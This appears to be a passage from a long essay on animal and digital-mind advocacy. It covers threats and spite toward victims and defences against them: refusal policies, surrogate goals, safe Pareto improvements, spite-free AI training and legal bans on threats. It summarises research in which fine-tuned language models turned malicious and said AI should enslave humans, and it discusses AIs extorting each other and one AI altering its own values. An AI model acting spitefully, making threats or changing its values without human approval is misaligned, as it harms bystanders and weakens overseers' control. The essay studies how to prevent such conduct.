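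Agreement with ten common justifications for eating meat fell by 5.2 percentage points after the moderate text and by 3.4 points after the radical one, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Participants could then donate to an animal charity, sign two petitions and subscribe to a newsletter about plant-based eating. The moderate text had no significant effect on these actions, and the radical text may have made people less willing to take them. The milder demand therefore changed beliefs at least as much, with less risk of backlash. Both texts were polite and differed in how much they demanded, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded to contempt.

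Advocates needn't avoid openly moral messages altogether. In *Forced to Face the Truth*, Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders, such as appeals to behave honestly or generously. On average, the reminders improved behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though 12 percent of the studies found that they significantly backfired. Reluctant listeners may also need time. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), a language model playing a hard-to-persuade person at first became less willing to cut back on meat, then more willing after about three rounds of conversation. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but the result is a reason for advocates to measure reactions more than once.

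Baumann thinks a fairly small amount of concern could prevent much of the suffering that indifference causes, provided it covers all sentient beings. If so, a campaign gives up less than it seems to by asking for modest changes. But in the model of threats with a fixed demand, victims were in most danger when concern was moderate, which is a reason not to settle for modest changes. Which consideration matters more depends on how likely threats are, and a campaign's tone has little effect on that.

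### How much weight to give other people's backlash

An advocate who softens a fair demand because others might react badly could be rewarding them for it. The philosopher Joseph Heath discusses this problem in an essay on political backlash. If a country should admit more immigrants but its leaders hold back only because racists would be furious, racists have gained a "bigot's veto" over policy. On that view, the people who carry out the backlash are entirely to blame for it.

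Heath finds this too easy because it assumes that one's own side is simply right, when most political disputes involve several real values that people weigh differently. Heath thinks responsibility comes in degrees, so somebody who provokes a predictable and avoidable backlash can be partly responsible for it, even if others bear most of the responsibility. Heath suggests that to stay blameless, advocates should acknowledge reasonable disagreement, avoid demanding symbolic surrender when they can get nearly everything they want in practice, and not let their own extremists dictate policy. Opponents have less reason to keep fighting if they can accept defeat without humiliation.

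An expected-value calculation can strongly favour moderation. Suppose a full ban on cages would prevent 100 units of suffering if it lasted, but has a 40 percent chance of provoking a reaction that adds 80 units. Its expected benefit is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. A partial ban that prevents 60 units without provoking a reaction would be better. Heath points out that such calculations don't settle what anyone is obliged to do.

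They also leave out what opponents learn. Suppose a group announces that it will mistreat hens unless campaigners drop the ban. If the campaigners give in, the group and everyone watching will learn that threatening hens works. A farmer who votes against the ban because a campaigner called him a murderer is different, since he isn't trying to extract anything. Advocates should give his reaction about as much weight as any other foreseeable consequence, but they should give much less weight to harm that somebody threatens in order to stop them. Giving threatened harm no weight would be hard to defend if the threat were real and the harm enormous.

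Abandoning a ban would also please spiteful opponents, because it would mean the advocates had lost. Advocates can usually drop insults without rewarding anybody, and should preferably do so before anyone makes a threat. They should be slower to drop a demand they still think is fair.

Heath's advice fits disputes between people better than disputes about animals. When campaigners settle for 95 percent of what they want, the hens still in cages bear the loss, and they have no say in the compromise. Someone who regards factory farming as an atrocity may also deny that the disagreement is reasonable. They can still acknowledge that a rancher cares about a livelihood or a tradition without agreeing that cages are acceptable.

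### What a gentler tone leaves in place

In the first worked example of spite, harming the victims gained the agent 5 and lost it 2. If a more respectful campaign reduced the agent's spite from 0.1 to 0.03, the gain would be only 1.5, and the agent would leave the victims alone. But a respectful campaign may also persuade more people. If the campaign also raised the rival's concern from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain would be 2.1, slightly more than the loss, so the agent would harm the victims.

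Reducing spite doesn't make a target harder to extort. If the target thinks a threat to cause 100 units of suffering is 80 percent likely to be real, the same rise in concern increases the most it would concede from 40 to 56. The threatener may have nothing against the campaigners. Their tone helps against this kind of threatener only if it leads the threatener to care about the victims too.

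## How future agents could be made harder to threaten and less spiteful

Protection against agents who make threats without holding a grudge against campaigners has to come from how the agents involved are designed or from the rules they live under. Each of the main proposals would block one step of the argument that wider moral concern could backfire.

| Defence | What it would prevent | Who would have to adopt it |
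|---|---|---|
| Refusing threats | Concern being useful as leverage (part of premise 4) | The caring agent |
| Surrogate goals, which give threateners something harmless to attack | Threats ending in real suffering (premise 5) | The caring agent, though the threatener has to believe in them |
| Safe Pareto improvements, which make failed bargaining less destructive | Threats ending in real suffering (premise 5) | Usually both sides |
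| Training without spite | The wish to hurt those who care (the rest of premise 4) | Developers of possible adversaries |
| Rules against threats | Harm being cheap to inflict (premise 3) | A group strong enough to enforce them |

### Refusing to give in

A firm policy of refusing threats can remove the reason to make them even if the agent sometimes gives in. In the model of threats, a demand of x stops being worth making once the chance of refusal exceeds x/(x + k), where k is what the threatener loses by inflicting the harm. If k is 5, the agent needs to refuse slightly more than two thirds of demands for 10 and slightly more than 90 percent of demands for 45. Giving in occasionally would spare some victims if a threatener ignored the policy. But the agent has to know k to set the rate, and no rate of refusal deters a threatener who gains from the cruelty itself.

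A refusal policy that threateners only half believe can be worse than none. Suppose a threatener expects ordinary targets to refuse a demand of 10 about 20 percent of the time. One target has sincerely resolved always to refuse, but the threatener sees only an even chance that the target means it. The threatener therefore estimates a 60 percent chance of refusal, which is below the two thirds needed to deter it, and makes the threat. The target refuses, and the victims suffer 100 units. Without the policy, their expected suffering would have been 20. The policy protects them only if the threatener is at least 58 percent sure that the target means it.

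Timing causes a similar problem. If the threatener committed to its threat before it heard of the policy, refusing to give in can only deter later threateners, while the present victims are harmed. Threateners may also punish an agent for adopting the policy, to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that they would aim this punishment at whatever the agent cares about most. For a compassionate agent, that could be the animals it was trying to protect.

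The agent also has to recognise a threat. Suppose a foreign power says it will shut down a server that houses a sanctuary for digital animals unless it receives 10 units of energy. If it has been running the server at its own expense and can no longer afford to, it is asking an ordinary price. If it took over the server to demand payment, it is committing extortion. The demand is worded the same way in both cases, and the difference is what the power would have done if it had known that nobody would ever pay. Baumann finds this distinction quite difficult to draw and suggests that teaching AI systems to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem.

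A warning of fair punishment looks like a threat because it also promises harm unless others comply. For example, a power might say it will seize the ships of anyone who breaks a treaty. An agent that ignored every such warning could not be held to its agreements, so others would have little reason to make any with it.

However, the worst cases may be the easiest to classify. Fair prices and proportionate penalties hardly ever involve deliberately tormenting bystanders, so an agent could refuse all demands backed by such torment and judge the rest individually. Cases where the suffering has another purpose would still be hard, such as when a company demands money to stop using software that suffers.

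Governments have tried refusing to give in to kidnappers, but the results have been mixed, as one would expect when kidnappers don't know whose citizens they have seized. Some language models also seemed inclined never to give in, but nobody has shown that this deters threats.

### Giving threateners something harmless to attack

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. In Baumann's example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Such spheres almost never occur, so the goal makes no difference to the agent's daily life. But someone who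 wants its money can now threaten to make a sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent.

The same approach could work for threats to cause suffering. Suppose a threatener demands 10 units of computing and says it will otherwise use 5 units to cause 100 units of suffering in simulated animals. The target refuses 40 percent of the time. Its designers create a worthless digital token, locked so that destroying it takes 4.9 units of computing. They build the target to give up exactly as much to save the token as it would to prevent the suffering.

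| | Threat to the animals | Threat to the token |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target refuses | 40% | 40% |
| Threatener's expected gain | 4 | 4.04 |
| Target's expected payment | 6 | 6 |
| Expected suffering | 40 units | 0 |

The threatener switches to threatening the token because that takes slightly fewer resources. The target gives in as often as before, so the threatener has no reason to resist the change. If the target refuses, a worthless token disappears and no animal suffers.

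This requires the threatener to believe that the target really cares about the token. If the threatener expects the target to refuse 60 percent of threats against the token, such a threat is worth only about 1 to it, and it will go back to threatening the animals. The target can't easily convince the threatener, because an agent that already cares about a token has a reason to hide it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building AI systems with the surrogate goal from the start. A threatener might also be able to check by running a faithful simulation of the target. If it still doesn't believe the target, the animals are in about as much danger as before, since the target still cares about them and responds to threats against them as it always did.

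The target must also bargain exactly as before. If it gives in to token threats more readily, it will attract more of them and lose more resources. If it gives in less readily, threateners will prefer to threaten the animals.

Matching the threat against a surrogate token to the threat against the animals is difficult because threateners differ. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener that privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation. Suppose one threatener would lose 5 by torturing the animals, and another would lose only 3 because nobody it trades with cares. If either would lose 4.9 by destroying the token, the first would threaten the token instead, but the second would still threaten the animals. Lowering that loss to 2.9 diverts both to the token but makes extortion more attractive. A demand of 10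 is then worth making whenever the chance of refusal is below about 78 percent, up from 67 percent for the first threatener.

Diverting threats to a token is also harder when many agents share a moral circle. If ten governments would each pay 2 to spare the animals, a threat against the animals could raise 20, while a threat against a token that only one government cares about could raise only 2. All ten would therefore have to care about the same token, but each would be tempted to leave that to the others to avoid paying. Baumann discusses such coordination problems but doesn't claim to have solved them.

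Surrogate goals also don't stop the target from losing resources. A humane AI that hands over its territory to save a token still leaves more of the future to an agent that may be indifferent to suffering. And people probably can't adopt such goals themselves. Voters who can't bear to see animals tortured won't care as much about a token, so they would have to delegate the bargaining to an AI that can adopt the goal.

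### What happened when researchers tried it

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models, using threats to burn money as the harmless substitute. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. They wanted the model to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

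Simply instructing the models worked poorly. Extra training on examples worked much better, and about as well as splitting the job into three separate prompts for detecting a surrogate threat, translating it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and responding to the translation. In the three-prompt method, the model decided how to respond without seeing the original wording. This kept the surrogate threat useful to the threatener, who would have no reason to use it if the model was less willing to give in, as it may be when it knows a threat is harmless.

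The researchers also checked whether the models began avoiding burning money in general. Across 1,216 situations without a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the extra training.

So a language model can be made to treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, at least when its only choices are to give in or refuse. Real targets have other options, such as running advertisements to counter the rumours, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also had no threatener choosing between the two threats, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

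### Making failed bargains less destructive

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* examines whether people who leave their bargaining to representatives, such as AI systems, can change their instructions so that everyone does at least as well as before, however the representatives would have played. Such a change is "safe" in that nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go or agree on what would be fair.

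*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken to show how this is possible. Each player can dare or swerve, and the players agree in advance to replace the original payoffs with better ones.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
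| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. A player whose opponent dares used to lose 10 by daring too, and now loses 5. A player whose opponent swerves used to gain 2 by daring, and now gains 1. Since both stakes have halved, the balance between them is unchanged, and a player should make the same choice as before. Whatever the two players choose, neither does worse than under the old payoffs, and a clash does far less damage.

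The players produce the new payoffs by making binding commitments. For instance, if both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they really clash and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve. The other improvements use an extra option in the original game that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The first player then gives part of that 8 to the second.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main result is that finding safe improvements is closely related to matching the outcomes of one game with those of another, as the table does. They also proved that the search is NP-complete under certain assumptions about how the representatives play, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that improvements were available much more often in randomly generated games when the players could pay each other. If the players can also bet with outsiders,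 an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

Powerful agents might use the idea to simulate a war instead of fighting it, and honour the result. That would defeat the purpose if the simulation were detailed enough that its victims could suffer.

### Whether agents would agree to this

An arrangement that would make everyone better off can still fail to attract anyone. An agent that expects a clash to do little damage may demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, worries that an agent that offers to take part might therefore face tougher demands, whether from other participants or from those who stay out. The two sides might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the bargaining problem they were trying to solve.

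In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied a method called renegotiation, in which agents keep their original demands but try to agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. For example, suppose one AI demands half of the control over a powerful successor, and another demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under renegotiation, they would make the same demands, but if neither gave way, both would propose a struggle for control without the device. Because they don't lower their demands, this doesn't make them easier to exploit.

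They identified conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and neither would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. But the conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently and be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Each must also believe that a counterpart who stays out won't bargain harder as a result. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda reports unpublished work suggesting that the agents may not need to commit independently. It also says that one of the 2024 algorithms needs repair, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

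Researchers still disagree about what an agent has to show others before they will join a safe arrangement. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. The prospect of the arrangement has made the agent bolder, even though it doesn't punish the counterpart for staying out. A compassionate civilisation could make the same mistake by bargaining harder because it expects threats to target a token instead of real victims. If a threatener then ignored the token, the real victims would be in more danger than before.

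DiGiovanni expects agents to use safe improvements by default, but thinks early mistakes could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also have to come before an agent's other bargaining commitments, because an agent that already expects threats to be harmless has less reason to keep its demands modest.

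So far, evidence about safe improvements comes almost entirely from mathematics and small computer experiments. DiGiovanni mentions one possible historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fought so that their armies didn't have to. DiGiovanni also found that current AI models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, which is a reason not to assume that they will discover these arrangements on their own.

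### Agents that want real suffering

None of this stops an agent whose aim is to hurt someone. In the first example of spite, the agent gains 5 by torturing its rival's animals and loses 2. If the rival minds the destruction of a token as much as the animals' suffering, destroying the token brings the spiteful agent another 5. An agent with enough resources would do both. The token would save the animals only if the agent had the resources for just one attack and the token took fewer resources to attack. Baumann suggests a version in which the rival minds the token only when somebody threatens it, so that the goal doesn't interfere with ordinary life. That version wouldn't save the animals even then, because a spiteful agent can attack without making a threat.

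A sadist has no interest in the token. An agent that wants a compassionate rival to grieve may also doubt that anyone would grieve for a token. A strongly spiteful agent has little reason to accept a safe improvement, because part of what it wants is for its rival to lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk has therefore broadened its work. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers motives for creating suffering outside conflict, and puts more emphasis on spite, sadism and punitiveness in AI systems.

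### Training AI systems without spite

Developers can start by not rewarding spite. Suppose they keep whichever of two agents scores higher, and one has 90 points while the other has 95. If the first can give up 1 point to lower the second's score by 10, it wins 89 to 85, although both agents end up worse off. If developers judged each agent only by its own score, the first would have no reason to do this.

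Competitions between AI systems can also create an incentive for spite. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so hurting an opponent can't improve its position. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes the results less reliable. Outsiders could also restore the incentive by publishing a combined ranking.

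The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests rewarding agents for benefiting others, replacing zero-sum games, and filtering vengeful behaviour out of human examples. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and train agents against it. The search might reveal a punishment so harsh that nobody triggered it during ordinary training.

Filtering obviously spiteful examples out of training data might not be enough, because training can change a model's character in unexpected ways. In one experiment from research listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, although the code had nothing to do with either. In another experiment, a model trained to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture gave misaligned answers about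 16 percent of the time.

A technique called inoculation prompting may limit this. Developers ask for an unwanted trait while training on examples that contain it, then remove the request when they use the model. In a simple test by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions asked for Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the request was removed. Developers might similarly ask for spite whenever the training examples contain it. Later work found that prompts similar to the original request can bring the unwanted trait back, so the method may hide some of the problem instead of removing it.

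To explain such broad effects, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to play many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If so, rewarding one malicious act could make the model more likely to play a generally malicious character. They recommend adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training data, which fits the earlier finding that stories about well-behaved AI systems made a model less misaligned.

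Developers also need to tell spite from justified punishment, because an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to cheat. One test would let an agent give up resources to punish a cheat who could never cheat again, when nobody else would find out. Punishing would then deter nobody, so an agent that still did it would appear to value the harm for its own sake. But a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently, or doubt that its choice was secret.

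Making an AI less spiteful could also weaken its bargaining position, since rivals may offer worse deals to an agent they don't fear. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may know little about the AI's motives or may already have made their commitments. It thinks work against spite is moderately more likely to help than harm. It isn't confident that such work can succeed in a system whose goals its developers no longer control, since nobody knows whether habits from early training would survive in the system's final goals.

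This defence protects animals or digital minds only if it works in the agents that might attack them. A compassionate developer can train its own AI to be kind, but not a rival's AI or an alien civilisation. Human factions need other remedies. DiGiovanni suggests arguing against pure retribution, the view that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, and strengthening checks and balances inside AI companies so that no malevolent person can take control of a powerful system.

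### Rules against threatening bystanders

Laws can make threats unprofitable without changing what anyone values. Suppose an institution catches half of all offenders and imposes a penalty of 30, so an offender expects to lose 15. If it punishes only those who carry out threats, a threatener who is refused loses 20 on average, instead of 5 without the law. A demand of 10 is then worth making only if the chance of refusal is below one third. If the institution punishes anyone who makes a threat, the threatener expects to lose 15 to gain at most 10. The law should therefore cover making threats as well as carrying them out, though the authorities may have nothing to investigate if the target quietly gives in.

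The 1979 International Convention against the Taking of Hostages requires countries to punish people who seize someone and threaten to harm them to force a third party to act. A similar rule could extend this protection from humans to animals and digital minds. People who care little about those victims might still support the rule, because a rival that gets away with extortion may extort them next.

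Such a rule would have to account for surrogate goals. If the law punished threats against animals but not threats against tokens, threateners would switch to tokens, but extortion overall would be more attractive than if the law punished both. Punishing both, but punishing threats against real victims somewhat more heavily, would discourage extortion while still steering any remaining threats towards tokens.

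Enforcement is the weak point. In the essay on risk factors for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann doubts that anyone knows how to police a society full of powerful, autonomous AI systems, or whether it can be done. Baumann also thinks that, for s-risks, technology that favours the defender may be an even bigger concern than technology that favours the attacker, because a power that nobody can invade has little reason to fear the consequences of what it does at home. People usually worry more about weapons that favour the attacker, because they tempt each side to strike first.

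Other powers could still refuse to trade with a power that makes threats. In the model, if the threatener lost 3 in trade as soon as it made a threat, a demand of 10 would be worth making only when the chance of refusal was below about 47 percent, instead of 67 percent. That would deter some threats, but not those from a power that expects most targets to give in or one that doesn't need trade. Powers that start out within reach of each other would do better to agree to ban threats before they separate, and to build the ban into the AI systems they send out.
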